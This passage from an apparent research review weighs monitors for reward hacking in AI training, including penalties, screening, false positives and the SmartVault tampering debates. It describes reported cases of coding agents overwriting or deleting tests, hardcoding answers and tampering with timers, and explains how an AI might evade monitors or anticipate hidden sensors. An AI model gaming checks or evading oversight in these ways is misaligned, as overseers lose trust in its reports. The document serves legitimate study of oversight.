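Different checks are likely to miss the same tampering. Seizing the data centre that stores the footage would defeat every camera at once, and a planner's search favours plans that exploit weaknesses the checks share. AI judges can share weaknesses too. Wong and colleagues found that when a model learned to evade one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges the model had never trained against fell by 30% to 34%. Adding similar sensors therefore gives much less protection than you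 would calculate by assuming that they fail independently. A developer who can't show that the checks fail separately has a reason to keep the single-alarm rule and accept losing some honest runs.

### What a penalty rewards

The break-even formula suits a choice between plans, but a system in training also learns from the verdicts. Kaplow draws the same distinction in law between approving future conduct, which is fairly similar to choosing a medical treatment, and punishing past conduct, which also affects what people decide to do.

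Suppose a system can either attempt a task honestly or tamper with the test. A pass earns a reward *R*, and a flag costs a penalty *P*. An honest attempt succeeds with probability *s*, and tampering always produces a pass. The monitor has recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, and it flags honest failures as often as honest successes. The expected rewards are

honest attempt: *sR* − *fP*

tampering: *R* − *rP*

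Honest effort pays better when *sR* − *fP* > *R* − *rP*, or

(*r* − *f*)*P* > (1 − *s*)*R*.

The right-hand side is the system's gain from tampering, which is the reward for all the attempts that would have failed without it. This gain is largest on hard tasks. The left-hand side is the extra penalty that tampering brings. A false positive reduces this deterrent as much as a miss does, because a system penalized for honest work has less to lose by tampering.

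The inequality agrees with figures from Wong and colleagues, who trained a small language model on programming problems it could pass by overwriting the test function. A pass earned 3.0, code that compiled earned another 0.5, and a flag cost 3.0. For a monitor with 90% accuracy, the paper puts the expected reward at 0.8 for hacking and about 1.25 for trying to solve the problem, with a success rate of about 35%. Both figures follow from the reward sizes:

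hacking: 3.0 + 0.5 − 0.9 × 3.0 = 0.8

trying: 0.35 × 3.0 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.25

The second sum works only if 10% of all honest attempts receive the penalty, including those that fail. The paper's wording applies the penalty to 10% of *correct* attempts, which would make trying worth about 1.45. The inequality, like the printed figure, applies the penalty across all honest attempts. It compares 0.8 × 3.0 = 2.4 with 0.65 × 3.0 = 1.95, and the gap of 0.45 equals the difference between 1.25 and 0.8.

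Honest work easily loses its advantage in this example. Before training, the model solved only 20% of the problems, and at that rate trying and hacking are both worth 0.8. If the monitor is 70% accurate and the model solves 35% of the problems, hacking is worth 1.4 and trying only 0.65.

### When more strictness deters less

A developer can make a monitor stricter by lowering the score at which it raises a flag. In signal detection theory, the study of decisions based on uncertain signals, this is called moving the criterion. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) illustrates it with an observer who judges from a scowl whether someone is angry. Angry people scowl more on average, but some calm people scowl more than some angry ones. An observer who starts counting fainter scowls as anger misses fewer angry people but mistakes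 more calm people for angry ones, and is no better at telling the two groups apart.

A stricter monitor has both higher recall (*r*) and a higher false-positive rate (*f*). Deterrence improves only if recall rises by more than the false-positive rate. If a change raises recall from 90% to 95% and the false-positive rate from 10% to 25%, the difference *r* − *f* falls from 80 to 70 percentage points. When the penalty equals the reward, this raises the success rate above which honest effort is the better choice from 20% to 30%, so the stricter monitor makes tampering more attractive on tasks with success rates between the two. A monitor that flags everything has *r* = *f* = 1 and no deterrent effect, since the penalty is the same whatever the system does.

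Kaplow's 2011 paper reaches the same result for legal sanctions. When people choose between a harmful act and a harmless one, deterrence is strongest at the threshold where a small change would shift the chances of a correct sanction and a mistaken one by the same amount. Unlike the break-even probability, this threshold doesn't depend on how common the harmful act is or how much damage it does.

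Kaplow then adds the possibility that fear of a mistaken sanction stops people from doing something useful, as when doctors avoid high-risk patients because of malpractice suits. He calls this chilling. The best standard of proof now depends on the harm done by bad acts, the value of good ones, how often the chance to do each arises, and how many people are close to changing their minds. The more opportunities there are for useful acts, the stronger the evidence should be before anyone imposes a sanction. Kaplow also criticises models that assign a fixed loss to each type of error, because the loss depends on how people respond to the rule. In training, the loss from false positives (C_fp above) likewise includes honest attempts that the system stops making.

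### When doing nothing pays better

A system in training may have the option of returning an empty or trivial answer. If the monitor never flags such an answer, doing nothing earns zero, and an honest attempt pays better only when

*sR* > *fP*.

If the penalty equals the reward *R*, an honest attempt is worth making only when the success rate is higher than the false-positive rate. If the system solves a hard task 5% of the time and the false-positive rate is 10%, an honest attempt is worth 0.05*R* − 0.10*R* = −0.05*R*, so the system does better not to try. The system abandons hard tasks first because the expected penalty is the same for every honest attempt, while the expected reward is lower on harder tasks.

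At this penalty, a system that can tamper would do so instead. With 90% recall, tampering is still worth 0.1*R*. Once the penalty exceeds about 1.11*R*, tampering is also worth less than zero, and doing nothing becomes the best choice. Wong and colleagues saw something similar in a few runs, in which the model stopped trying to solve the problems and submitted trivial code that the monitor didn't flag.

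The penalty therefore has to be large enough to deter tampering but small enough to keep honest attempts worthwhile:

(1 − *s*)*R* / (*r* − *f*) < *P* < *sR* / *f*.

For a monitor with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 10%, the limits are as follows.

| Honest success rate | Penalty must be above | Penalty must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.81*R* | 3.5*R* |
| 15% | 1.06*R* | 1.5*R* |
| 5% | 1.19*R* | 0.5*R* |

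No penalty satisfies both conditions in the last row. A suitable penalty exists only if *s* is greater than *f*/*r*, which is about 11% for this monitor. Below that success rate, no penalty can make honest effort the best choice.

A lower false-positive rate helps on hard tasks, even if recall falls considerably. A monitor that catches only 60% of tampering but wrongly flags 1% of honest attempts makes honest effort the best choice on the 5% task for any penalty between about 1.6*R* and 5*R*. Kaplow similarly notes that chilling can be a reason for heavier sanctions, because they allow a tougher standard of proof. In training, this is a reason to act on fewer, better-supported suspicions, the opposite of the conservative rule. But the calculation assumes that *r* and *f* stay fixed, and Wong and colleagues found that heavy penalties can teach a model to evade the monitor.

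A developer can also apply the rule literally and give a flagged run the same zero reward as any other failure. An honest attempt is then worth *s*(1 − *f*)*R*, and tampering is worth (1 − *r*)*R*. Neither is ever worth less than doing nothing, which earns zero, however hard the task. With the 90% monitor, the system still gains more by tampering than by trying honestly on any task it solves less than about 11% of the time.

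## How a suspected case is judged, and how often the verdict is wrong

The break-even formula and the penalty calculations take recall and the false-positive rate as given, but both rates depend on what happens after a monitor flags a run. A developer can treat the first alarm as the verdict or spend more resources on a review that may clear the run.

### One case from flag to verdict

*FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage check used at Microsoft Research on the runs of a small coding agent. Simple rules first flag runs with suspicious patterns, such as an edit to a file that the hidden tests also change. An AI judge then examines each flagged run, using the agent's actions, the code it submitted and the official fix.

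The judge's instructions include a case from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. SymPy's maximum and minimum functions used to raise an error when given no values. An existing test checked for that error, and an agent rewrote the test to expect an infinite value instead.

The edit could count as tampering because the agent removed a check that its own code would have failed. A rule against editing test files would fail the run at this point. But the official fix removes the same error, so correct code would also fail the old test, and the agent's new test checks for the behaviour that the fix introduces. Kim and colleagues therefore classify the case as a false positive. They tell the judge to clear an edit like this whenever the official fix would pass the new test.

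Closer inspection can also confirm a suspicion. In a run on the web framework Django, five rules fired, all about looking up outside or hidden material, and the reviewers confirmed that the agent had hacked the reward.

The judge can return a verdict of hacking, clean or unclear. Kim and colleagues warn the judge that most flagged runs are false positives and that "a false positive is more costly than an abstention". A suspicion that stays unclear never counts towards a verdict of hacking. This reverses the conservative rule and suits researchers who want to know how often an agent has provably cheated. An adjudicator deciding whether to accept the work could keep both stages and change only the last step, counting "unclear" as failure.

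About five of the judgements on test edits were borderline, because the agent had replaced an expected value with an equally strict one that matched its own unofficial solution. Such edits could be manipulation or an honest mistake about what the code should do. These cases would be much more common in ordinary use, where nobody has an official fix to compare with. Without one, the adjudicator in the SymPy case would know only that the agent had changed a test its code would otherwise have failed.

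### What "avoidably" adds

In the Alignment Research Center post, Christiano imagines the final stage as a debate about whether sensor tampering could have produced a set of recorded actions and observations. In AI safety, a debate usually means that two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Christiano doesn't set out a procedure, but presumably one side would search the record for anything suspicious and the other would offer innocent explanations. The debaters could find the two seconds that matter in months of footage, and the judge would only have to assess the points they raised.

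Christiano wants the judge to look for anything "avoidably funny". Cameras fail and networks drop out, so any long record contains oddities. A judge who rejected every odd record would reject nearly everything. The word "avoidably" limits the search to oddities the system could have avoided.

Suppose the vault's camera froze because a storm cut the power to the whole street. The vault's AI couldn't have prevented that, and the judge can confirm the power cut with the neighbours. But if the plan restarted the camera while a thief was in the building, the judge can reject the plan, because the planner could have scheduled the restart for an hour later.

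Under Christiano's standard, the system has to show that it had no cleaner way to do the job, whereas normally an accuser would have to show that the restart hid a theft. Often the planner can propose the plan again without the restart.

Coding agents also do suspicious things they could easily avoid. In the EvilGenie experiments, Gabor and colleagues found that Google's Gemini agent sometimes deleted the test script after its code had passed. The code was correct in each of these cases, and the researchers think the agent had learned in training to tidy up its own files. An adjudicator using Christiano's standard would fail these correct solutions, because the agent had no need to delete anything. The loss is small if the developer tells agents in advance to leave test files alone and they comply. Otherwise the agent will keep losing credit for correct solutions.

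The standard is harder to apply when the planner can't find a cleaner version of the plan. Either the odd step was necessary or the plan worked only because of tampering, and the judge may be unable to tell which. A skilled debater can also nearly always name, in hindsight, something the system might have done differently. The judge then has to decide how much the system would have given up by doing that instead, which brings back some of the difficult judgement the standard was meant to remove.

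### Sensors the system doesn't know about

If arguing over the existing record doesn't settle a case, the overseers can look for new evidence. One proposal is to keep a sensor out of the AI's training. The SmartVault's owner could install a second camera on its own circuit and never show its footage to the predictor, so the planner would have no reason to choose actions that fool that camera. If the main camera shows the diamond and the hidden one shows an empty pedestal, the overseers have caught the tampering.

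Christiano's counterexample is an AI that works out that the extra camera exists. It might notice the camera or infer its position from what it knows about the owner's habits. It wouldn't have to be certain, because it could allow for any sensor the owner might plausibly have installed. The same problem affects a model that answers questions by predicting what people would believe. It could predict what they would believe after seeing all the sensors, which may not be much harder than predicting what they would believe after seeing only one.

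Supporters of the proposal reply that the owner controls the training data. If all the data predates the camera and leaves out the owner's earlier choices about sensors, the AI is unlikely to have learned a plan that accounts for this particular camera. That is a good answer for a system with narrow knowledge. But a system that knows a great deal about human civilisation also knows that people can build microphones and hide cameras, and removing that knowledge without damaging its other abilities would be hard.

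A hidden sensor also becomes less useful the more often developers use it. If they check it each time they choose between training methods, they will tend to keep methods that score well on it, whether or not those methods produce honest behaviour.

### Experiments designed by another AI

After the plan has finished, the overseers could also ask another AI to design an experiment that would expose any misunderstanding of the situation, and then run it. For example, the AI might guide them through building an X-ray machine that shows the vault is empty.

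Christiano gave two reasons why this could fail. First, there may be no experiment that can reveal the tampering, because the tampering may have disabled the necessary equipment. Second, an AI asked to prove tampering could tamper with the sensors itself and present the result as a discovery. If it could do this in any situation, the overseers would learn nothing from a positive result, and an adjudicator who counted every positive result as grounds for doubt would reject every plan.

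One reply is to allow only experiments that people understand well enough to be sure they don't tamper with anything, but experiments that simple may be too weak to expose a much more capable system. Another is to compare effort, on the theory that exposing real tampering should take fewer steps than faking the evidence from scratch.

Christiano answered the second reply with arithmetic. If 10*N* + 100 steps of tampering take *N* steps to expose, then 200 steps of tampering take 10 steps to expose, far fewer than the about 100 needed to fake the evidence. But 2,100 steps of tampering take 200 steps to expose, which is more than faking the evidence would take, so a test based on effort would treat the most thorough tampering as the least suspicious.

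Christiano claimed only that these failures are possible, because he was looking for a method that works even in the worst case. Judging today's coding agents is a more modest problem. Tests the agent never sees are a kind of hidden sensor, and they do catch some reward hacking.

### AI critics

The human judge can also be wrong, and the AI critic from the 2021 SmartVault report could point out possible mistakes here too. In training, the developers lose only some examples to its caveats, but under the conservative rule a single caveat can be enough to reject a plan. A critic rewarded for creating doubt would get every plan rejected, so either a second system has to be able to answer its objections, or the judge has to ignore doubts that the planner could not have avoided.

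Judges also need to check a critic's claims against the record. Kim and colleagues require their AI judge to support every accusation with an exact quotation from the run. In *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026), a small monitor with access to the full log flagged all 25 runs that contained a particular exploit and none of 25 similar honest runs, but all 25 of its explanations accused the agent of something it hadn't done. A reviewer who checked these explanations carefully might have dismissed 25 correct flags.

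### The measurement tampering benchmark

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure how well automated methods can detect tampering. The team, based at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built four datasets. Each example contains a piece of text, several sensor readings and a true outcome that the detector doesn't see during training.

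In the trusted set, which contains the easier examples, the sensor readings always match the truth. In the untrusted set they sometimes don't, and the detector isn't told when. When every sensor shows success, the example is a real positive if the outcome happened and a fake positive if it didn't. The detector has to tell the two apart.

| Dataset | True outcome | Sensors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
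| Diamond in a vault | A short program leaves the diamond in the vault | The vault's shine, hardness and printed description | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story meets its profit target | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transactions | The best technique beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | A text meets a condition that triggers certain edits | Whether the edited text has three features | The best technique beat the baselines but fell well short of the ceiling |
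| Function correctness | A program is correct | The results of its test cases | No technique beat the simple baselines |

The simple baselines were models trained directly on the sensor readings, either from the trusted set or from all the data. The upper bound was a detector trained on the true outcomes. The paper gives conflicting accounts of how close the best techniques came to that detector's performance on the diamond dataset.

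The technique that did best on the stories and the text properties relied on disagreement between sensors. A failed attempt at tampering may fool one sensor but not another. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to separate these inconsistent examples from trusted ones. The classifier also recognised, to some extent, tampering that had fooled every sensor. This gives developers a reason to keep several sensors even when one would be enough to measure success.

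The weakest results were on function correctness, the dataset most like real software work. The examples were also fixed in advance, so the detectors were never tested against a system that was learning to evade them. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose later tested a wide range of detectors of unusual internal activity and found none that worked across all their models and tasks (*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, 2025).

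### Three checks on coding agents

More recent studies measure errors on records of agents at work. For EvilGenie, first released in November 2025, Gabor and colleagues gave 154 hard programming problems to OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, running models that are now well out of date. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. People reviewed the runs that any check had flagged.

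The paper's percentages imply roughly the following error counts. The figures for the AI judge, GPT-5, cover only the Codex and Claude runs.

| Check | Honest runs flagged | Reward hacking missed |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | 4 (about 1%) | 7 of 14 runs |
| GPT-5 as judge | 3 (about 1%) | 2 of 12 runs |
| Detection of edits to test files | 5 (about 1%) | 13 of 14 runs |

Each of the three checks wrongly flagged about 1% of honest runs, but they missed very different amounts of reward hacking. The file-edit detector missed the most because most cheating agents wrote the expected answers into their code and left the test files alone. Its five false positives were the runs in which Gemini deleted the test script. It also flagged a sixth Gemini run, in which the agent removed the script's time limit. Gabor and colleagues counted that run as reward hacking, although the submitted solution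 was correct.

Three of the seven runs that the held-out tests missed had failed some of the visible tests, so an adjudicator would have rejected them anyway. The other four passed every test. Both of GPT-5's misses involved a problem with an incorrect test case. The judge saw the problem and the agent's code but not the tests, so it could easily mistake code written to match the faulty test for an honest error. An adjudicator therefore needs to see the sensor, in this case the tests, as well as the agent's work.

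The choice of judge also matters. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, missed six of the 12 cases. Every check's true miss rate could be higher, because the reviewers only spot-checked the runs that nothing had flagged. Gabor and colleagues also expect AI judges to do worse on large software projects than on short contest problems.

### Why a held-out test flags honest code

The held-out tests raised an alarm when a program passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test, which happened in fourteen runs. Seven were reward hacking, and three used a shortcut that worked for many inputs without solving the whole problem. The other four were honest attempts, of which three used an algorithm that was too slow and one overlooked an unusual input.

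An honest agent produces this pattern because it keeps fixing its code until the visible tests pass. Any bugs that remain are ones those tests don't reveal, and a hidden test with a larger or stranger input may reveal them. Suppose a program gives the wrong answer on a random 2% of inputs, and there are 23 visible tests and 10 hidden ones. The chance that it passes all the visible tests and then fails at least one hidden test is

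0.98²³ × (1 − 0.98¹⁰) ≈ 0.63 × 0.18 ≈ 11%.

The number of failures can help separate the two cases. Each of the four honest programs failed only one hidden test, whereas a program that merely stores the visible answers should fail most hidden tests. But agents often combine stored answers with a partly working solution, so a single failure doesn't prove that a program is honest.

The code in these four runs was faulty, so an adjudicator would be right to reject it. But calling the fault tampering is a mistake, and it matters if the developer punishes suspected tampering more heavily than ordinary failure.

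*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) avoids this mistake by requiring two kinds of evidence. It counts a run as a confirmed hack only if a detector finds a known cheating mechanism in the code and the program passes the ordinary test but fails a stricter one. Either kind of evidence is weak alone, because the suspicious code may never have run and the stricter test may fail a program for an unrelated reason. An adjudicator using the conservative rule would still fail a run with only one kind of evidence, but could record it as doubtful and reserve the tampering label for confirmed cases.

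### Cheating or just failing

Kezendirane tested whether AI monitors can tell cheating from honest failure. The agent had to match customer orders with delivery records, and it could see and inflate a completion score. To determine which runs involved cheating, Kezendirane replayed each run, undid the suspicious action in the final result and checked whether the score fell. An adjudicator who can replay a run could settle some doubtful cases this way.

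The main experiment had 60 runs, including 14 attempts to exploit the score and 35 honest failures. In 29 of those failures, the score was higher than the agent's real progress, just as it would be after successful cheating. With one set of instructions, a small Llama monitor caught 13 of the 14 attempts but also flagged 20 of the 35 honest failures. With different instructions, it flagged none of the honest failures but caught only four attempts. Changing the instructions mostly moved the threshold for flagging a run and did not make the monitor much better at telling exploit attempts from honest failures.

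Given the same evidence, a more capable monitor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, caught nine of the 14 exploits and wrongly flagged one honest failure. Two fixed rules written for the known exploits caught all 14 and also raised one false alarm. Fourteen exploits are too few for precise estimates, but the results suggest that simple rules work best for known exploits and that using a better monitor helps more than rewording a weak one's instructions.

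The rules and Gemini both missed all 25 new examples of an exploit that neither the rules nor Gemini's instructions described. Gemini missed them even when its instructions defined manipulation by its effect on the score. Yet its explanations usually mentioned the actions that had inflated the score, so an adjudicator who read the explanation and ignored the verdict would have had good reason for doubt.

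### Monitors on confirmed honest runs

To measure a false-positive rate, researchers need runs they know are honest. METR's MALT dataset, released in October 2025, includes 1,014 runs that people reviewed and confirmed as benign. It also has 103 examples of models hacking the reward without being told to, and many runs showing other unwanted behaviour. The tasks involve software and research, and many are longer and more varied than contest problems.

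MALT contains another 8,229 runs that METR presumed to be benign but didn't check individually. METR estimates that about 6% of these have the wrong label. That error rate would be a serious problem for measuring a monitor with a false-positive rate of 5%, because many of its apparent false alarms could be correct detections.

METR gave the reviewed runs to several language models and asked each model to rate how suspicious each run was, from 0 to 10. GPT-5 did best, rating a random reward-hacking run as more suspicious than a random benign one about 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the threshold set to flag 5% of benign runs, the best monitor caught 87% of the reward hacking. On the reviewed runs, this would mean roughly 90 correct flags and 51 false ones. A larger share of flags would be false wherever reward hacking is rarer than in these runs.

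METR chose 5% because its staff could review about that many false alarms during an evaluation. Weighing the harm from false alarms against the harm from missed cases might justify a very different threshold. Gabor and colleagues report a similar result for the monitor METR used in its GPT-5 evaluation. The monitor wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs and missed 16.7% of the reward hacking.

Some of the misses in METR's tests were obvious to a person. One monitor gave a score of 0 to a run in which the agent had tampered with the clock that timed its program. The monitors also tended to give scores of either 0 or 10, with few in between. This is a problem for the conservative rule, which needs scores that reflect uncertainty. A developer who trusts these scores will see very few ambiguous outcomes, even if the evidence in many runs is unclear. Comparing several monitors or having people review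 a sample of cleared runs could reveal some of these unclear cases.

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026, examined how oversight might deteriorate, and in December the institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. If adjudicators can see less of how a model reached its result, they will rule out tampering in fewer cases. More cases may then be judged ambiguous, and the conservative rule would reject more honest work even if models tampered no more than before.

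## What wrongly flagged runs do to training

When a developer trains on a monitor's verdicts, the model also learns from the monitor's mistakes. The penalty calculations treated a false positive as a loss of reward for honest work in general. In a real training run, each wrong flag applies to particular code, and the model becomes less likely to write similar code. The harm depends on the pattern of the monitor's errors and on whether the developer penalises flagged runs or screens them out.

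### How a penalty spreads blame

Most experiments on this question use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method for language models. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe one round of it. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and a checker gives each attempt a reward. The algorithm then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

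advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

It adjusts the model so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and attempts with a negative advantage become less likely.

The advantage is a single number for the whole attempt. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that, when the only reward comes at the end, GRPO gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt the same credit. That credit reflects how well the attempt did compared with others, but not which lines of code made the difference. *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) gives the example of two answers that differ only in their last token, where one succeeds and the other fails. The algorithm encourages the first eight tokens in the successful answer and discourages the same eight tokens in the other.

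With accurate rewards, much of this misplaced credit cancels out over many attempts, because sound steps appear more often in successes than in failures. Wrong flags weaken that pattern. If a monitor keeps flagging an honest habit, such as writing long comments, the blame doesn't cancel out, and the model loses the habit and whatever usually accompanies it.

This example uses the rewards from the coding experiments by Wong and colleagues, in which a correct program gets 3.5, a wrong program that compiles gets 0.5, and a flag subtracts 3.0. Suppose the model makes four honest attempts at a problem and two are correct. The table gives the advantage of each attempt.

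| Attempt | No flags | Monitor flags A | Monitor flags C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A (correct)** | +1.00 | −0.58 | +0.90 |
| **B (correct)** | +1.00 | +1.73 | +0.90 |
| **C (wrong)** | −1.00 | −0.58 | −1.51 |
| **D (wrong)** | −1.00 | −0.58 | −0.30 |

When the monitor flags A, a correct program, training pushes against it as hard as against the two wrong ones, even if A and B are nearly identical. When the monitor flags C, an honest failure, training pushes against it five times as hard as against D.

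A wrongly flagged honest failure can end with a lower reward than a run that really tampered. A tampered run that the monitor catches keeps its 3.0 for passing the tests, loses 3.0 for the flag and ends with 0.5. A wrongly flagged failure has no pass reward to offset the penalty, so it ends with −2.5. A developer can avoid this by withdrawing the pass reward from flagged runs and not penalizing flagged failures, which applies the conservative rule literally.

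False alarms do less damage if they affect every attempt in the group. If the monitor flags all four attempts, perhaps because the task asks for new tests, every reward falls by 3.0 and so does the average. The advantages therefore stay the same, and the model learns as if the monitor had flagged nothing.

### How screening shrinks the batch

Screening also leaves the flagged attempt out of the group average. If the monitor wrongly screens out A, the group still contains one correct program, with an advantage of +1.41, and two wrong ones, with an advantage of −0.71 each. Training does not penalize A's code.

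With screening, the developer loses training data instead. If the monitor screens out both A and B, the remaining attempts have equal rewards and the model learns nothing from the group. Flagging all four attempts also wastes the group under screening, though it does no harm under a penalty. Wong and colleagues used batches of 256 attempts, 16 at each of 16 problems. A monitor that flags half of them leaves at most 128 useful attempts.

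A smaller batch also gives undetected tampering more influence. Correct answers are rare on hard problems, so a tampered attempt that the monitor misses may have one of the few high rewards left. Tampering can then spread within a few training steps, even if the monitor still judges most attempts correctly. In one failed run, screening removed more than half of the batch, and tampering came to dominate what remained. The researchers saw this over-screening in only one or two runs.

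### Penalty and screening compared

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, compared the two methods on 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small openly available model, for 200 steps. In the prompt, they told the model that a function called run_tests would evaluate its answer, but not that it could replace this function by writing its own with the same name.

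Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack the reward in 0.09% of its answers. Without a monitor, it discovered the loophole in every training run, usually after 80 to 100 steps. The finished models hacked the reward in 79% of their answers, meaning here that their code passed only their own version of the tests. In another 14%, they replaced the tests even though their solution was correct.

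The researchers tried penalties and screening with five monitors, running each combination with three random seeds. The first monitor had exact labels, obtained by running the real tests. For the second and third, the researchers flipped some of these labels at random, leaving 90% and 70% correct. The fourth was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and the fifth was an AI judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. The penalty equalled the reward for a correct solution. The baseline was a model trained on the same problems without the loophole.

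| Monitor | Penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| Exact labels | Almost no hacking; better performance than the baseline | 0.9% hacking; better performance than the baseline |
| Random errors (90% or 70% accurate) | Less hacking than with screening, but more lost performance | More hacking than with a penalty, but less lost performance |
| Probe | No hacking | One run of three learned to hack |
| AI judge | Some protection, with a marked loss of performance | Two runs of three learned to hack, with a marked loss of performance |

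Models trained with more accurate monitors solved more problems. Monitor accuracy correlated with final performance at 0.83 for screening and 0.75 for penalties. At the same accuracy, screening led to performance about 2.3 percentage points higher than penalties did (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). The researchers attribute the gap to the way GRPO spreads a penalty over the whole answer. That explanation is consistent with GRPO's arithmetic, but they didn't test it by penalising only the offending lines.

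The monitors' accuracy had no clear relationship with how much the models hacked. Most runs either avoided hacking or ended with rates of 40% to 60%. Across all the monitors, hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs but only one penalty run. The probe was right about 80% of the time during the penalty runs and prevented hacking in all three. With the 90% monitor, the model learned to hack in one of the three penalty runs.

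This makes sense if accuracy mostly measured false positives. When tampering is rare, a monitor's accuracy depends mainly on how often it avoids flagging honest runs, which affects how well the model learns. Stopping tampering depends more on recall. The AI judge caught about 85% to 95% of the hacks but was right about only half of all runs, so it must have flagged a large share of the honest ones. When used as a penalty, it reduced hacking but badly slowed learning.

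The researchers had expected the baseline to be the upper limit on performance, so the good results with exact labels surprised them. To explain this, they suggest that the baseline model may have picked up a similar bad habit that had no visible effect without the loophole, or that hacking goes together with poor reasoning. If the result holds up, a monitor can make some mistakes before performance falls below the baseline.

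The penalty failed in one run with the 90% monitor because it was too small. Tampering still earned 0.8 on average, more than the 0.5 for an honest answer that fails, so training favoured tampering on problems the model couldn't solve. The researchers calculate that a penalty of 4.0 would lower the average for tampering to −0.10, but a wrongly flagged honest answer would also lose 4.0.

### Random errors and repeated errors

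Rad and colleagues offer a theory of how random mistakes affect GRPO. They describe the checker by *J*, the share of good attempts it rewards minus the share of bad attempts it rewards. When *J* is positive, the model improves. When it is negative, the model gets worse. Suppose a developer counts every flagged pass as a failure. The checker then rewards a share 1 − *f* of honest passes and a share 1 − *r* of tampered ones, so

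*J* = (1 − *f*) − (1 − *r*) = *r* − *f*.

The same difference determines how well a penalty deters tampering. If a monitor's errors are random, the difference is 0.8 at 90% accuracy and 0.4 at 70%.

In this theory, random errors slow learning but don't change its final result. Rad and colleagues trained a small model on Python problems with randomly altered rewards and confirmed that accuracy rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative. But developers have limited time and computing power. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) found that random errors also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or when the algorithm includes a term that keeps the model close to its starting point. A fixed budget of 200 steps may partly explain why the 70% monitor reduced performance.

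Real checkers tend to repeat the same mistakes. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied this with sums of decimal numbers, where they could control every error. In one experiment, the checker rejected correct answers that used a common notation for marking formulas. The models first stopped using it, then learned to do the sums, and eventually performed about as well as models trained with a perfect checker. The effect was more serious when the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Gupta and Joshi report that progress stalled and the model began answering in Chinese.

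A model loses nothing by giving up a notation, but a monitor for tampering may flag useful actions. If the monitor flags every edit to a test file, the model will probably stop editing tests even when a task requires it.

Wrongly accepted answers did much more damage than wrongly rejected ones. When Egashira and colleagues rewarded every answer containing the word "python", final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a perfect checker. The model learned to write code with a made-up output instead of doing the sum. When the word was "Certainly", the model added it to the front of its working, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The triggers are artificial, but the comparison suggests that a developer who has to choose should usually tolerate false positives rather than missed tampering.

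False positives are still a serious practical problem. *TinyV* (2025) describes wrongly rejected answers as pervasive in this kind of training, and Gupta and Joshi note that 38.5% of the 226,000 rejected answers in its audit were correct. Adding a small model to recheck rejected answers improved final results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step only 6% slower. Rechecking flagged runs might similarly rescue honest work, though it would also give some tampered runs another chance to pass.

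Wrong rejections may be concentrated on hard problems, where correct examples are most useful for training. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter. A monitor with a similar bias would remove many of the rare successes on hard problems, while its average false-positive rate still looked acceptable.

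### The larger follow-up

In the November 2026 follow-up, Wong and colleagues trained the same small model in three environments, with ten seeds per set-up. The coding environment had the same loophole as before. In a medical chat environment, patients suggested their own diagnosis, which was wrong half the time, and the model earned partial credit for agreeing with a wrong suggestion. In the third, the model wrote short biographies for a reward that gave extra weight to detail, and it learned to invent facts. The chat and biography environments involve reward hacking but not tampering in the strict sense.

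The researchers generally set each monitor's threshold to produce a 5% false-positive rate on validation data. They first tried ordinary penalties in the coding environment. Most runs still learned to hack, and the trained models solved fewer problems than a model trained without the loophole. Models trained with the probe solved slightly fewer problems than the original model did before any training.

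Monitors with random errors did as well as or better than these real monitors, even when the real ones were at least as accurate before training. A real monitor keeps making the same mistakes, which the model can learn, while random errors have no pattern. A developer therefore can't choose a monitor by its test score alone.

On the validation data, the AI judges Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 had similar accuracy (about 85.7% and 85.2%), similar false-positive rates and almost the same recall. But when Wong and colleagues used them in training, the models monitored by GLM 5.1 ended up solving 19.4% of the problems, compared with 12.7% for those monitored by Qwen3 235B. More capable judges generally did better, although the study tested only four.

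Screening with exact labels looked successful in the first study but failed in four of the follow-up's ten runs. The labels counted an answer as hacking only if it replaced the tests and the real solution was wrong. Some answers replaced the tests but solved the problem anyway, and others tried to cheat and still failed. Both kinds stayed in the training data, so the model kept learning to replace the tests. The follow-up trained for twice as long, which may explain part of the difference, but the first study also had only three runs. If 40% of runs fail, three runs will all succeed about 22% of the time.

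These failures support a broader rule. A developer who screens out every answer that replaces the tests would lose some correct solutions but also stop reinforcing the habit that leads to tampering. Judging exactly whether each run was honest may therefore not give the best training signal.

### Why a high false-positive rate can help

Wong and colleagues recommend setting monitors for high recall and accepting a high false-positive rate. That rate can be very high. The table gives results for several of their probes on held-out examples from the environments where they used those probes.

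| Probe and setting | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, strict | 13% | 0.8% |
| Coding, standard | 51% | 9.6% |
| Coding, sensitive | 88% | 39.7% |
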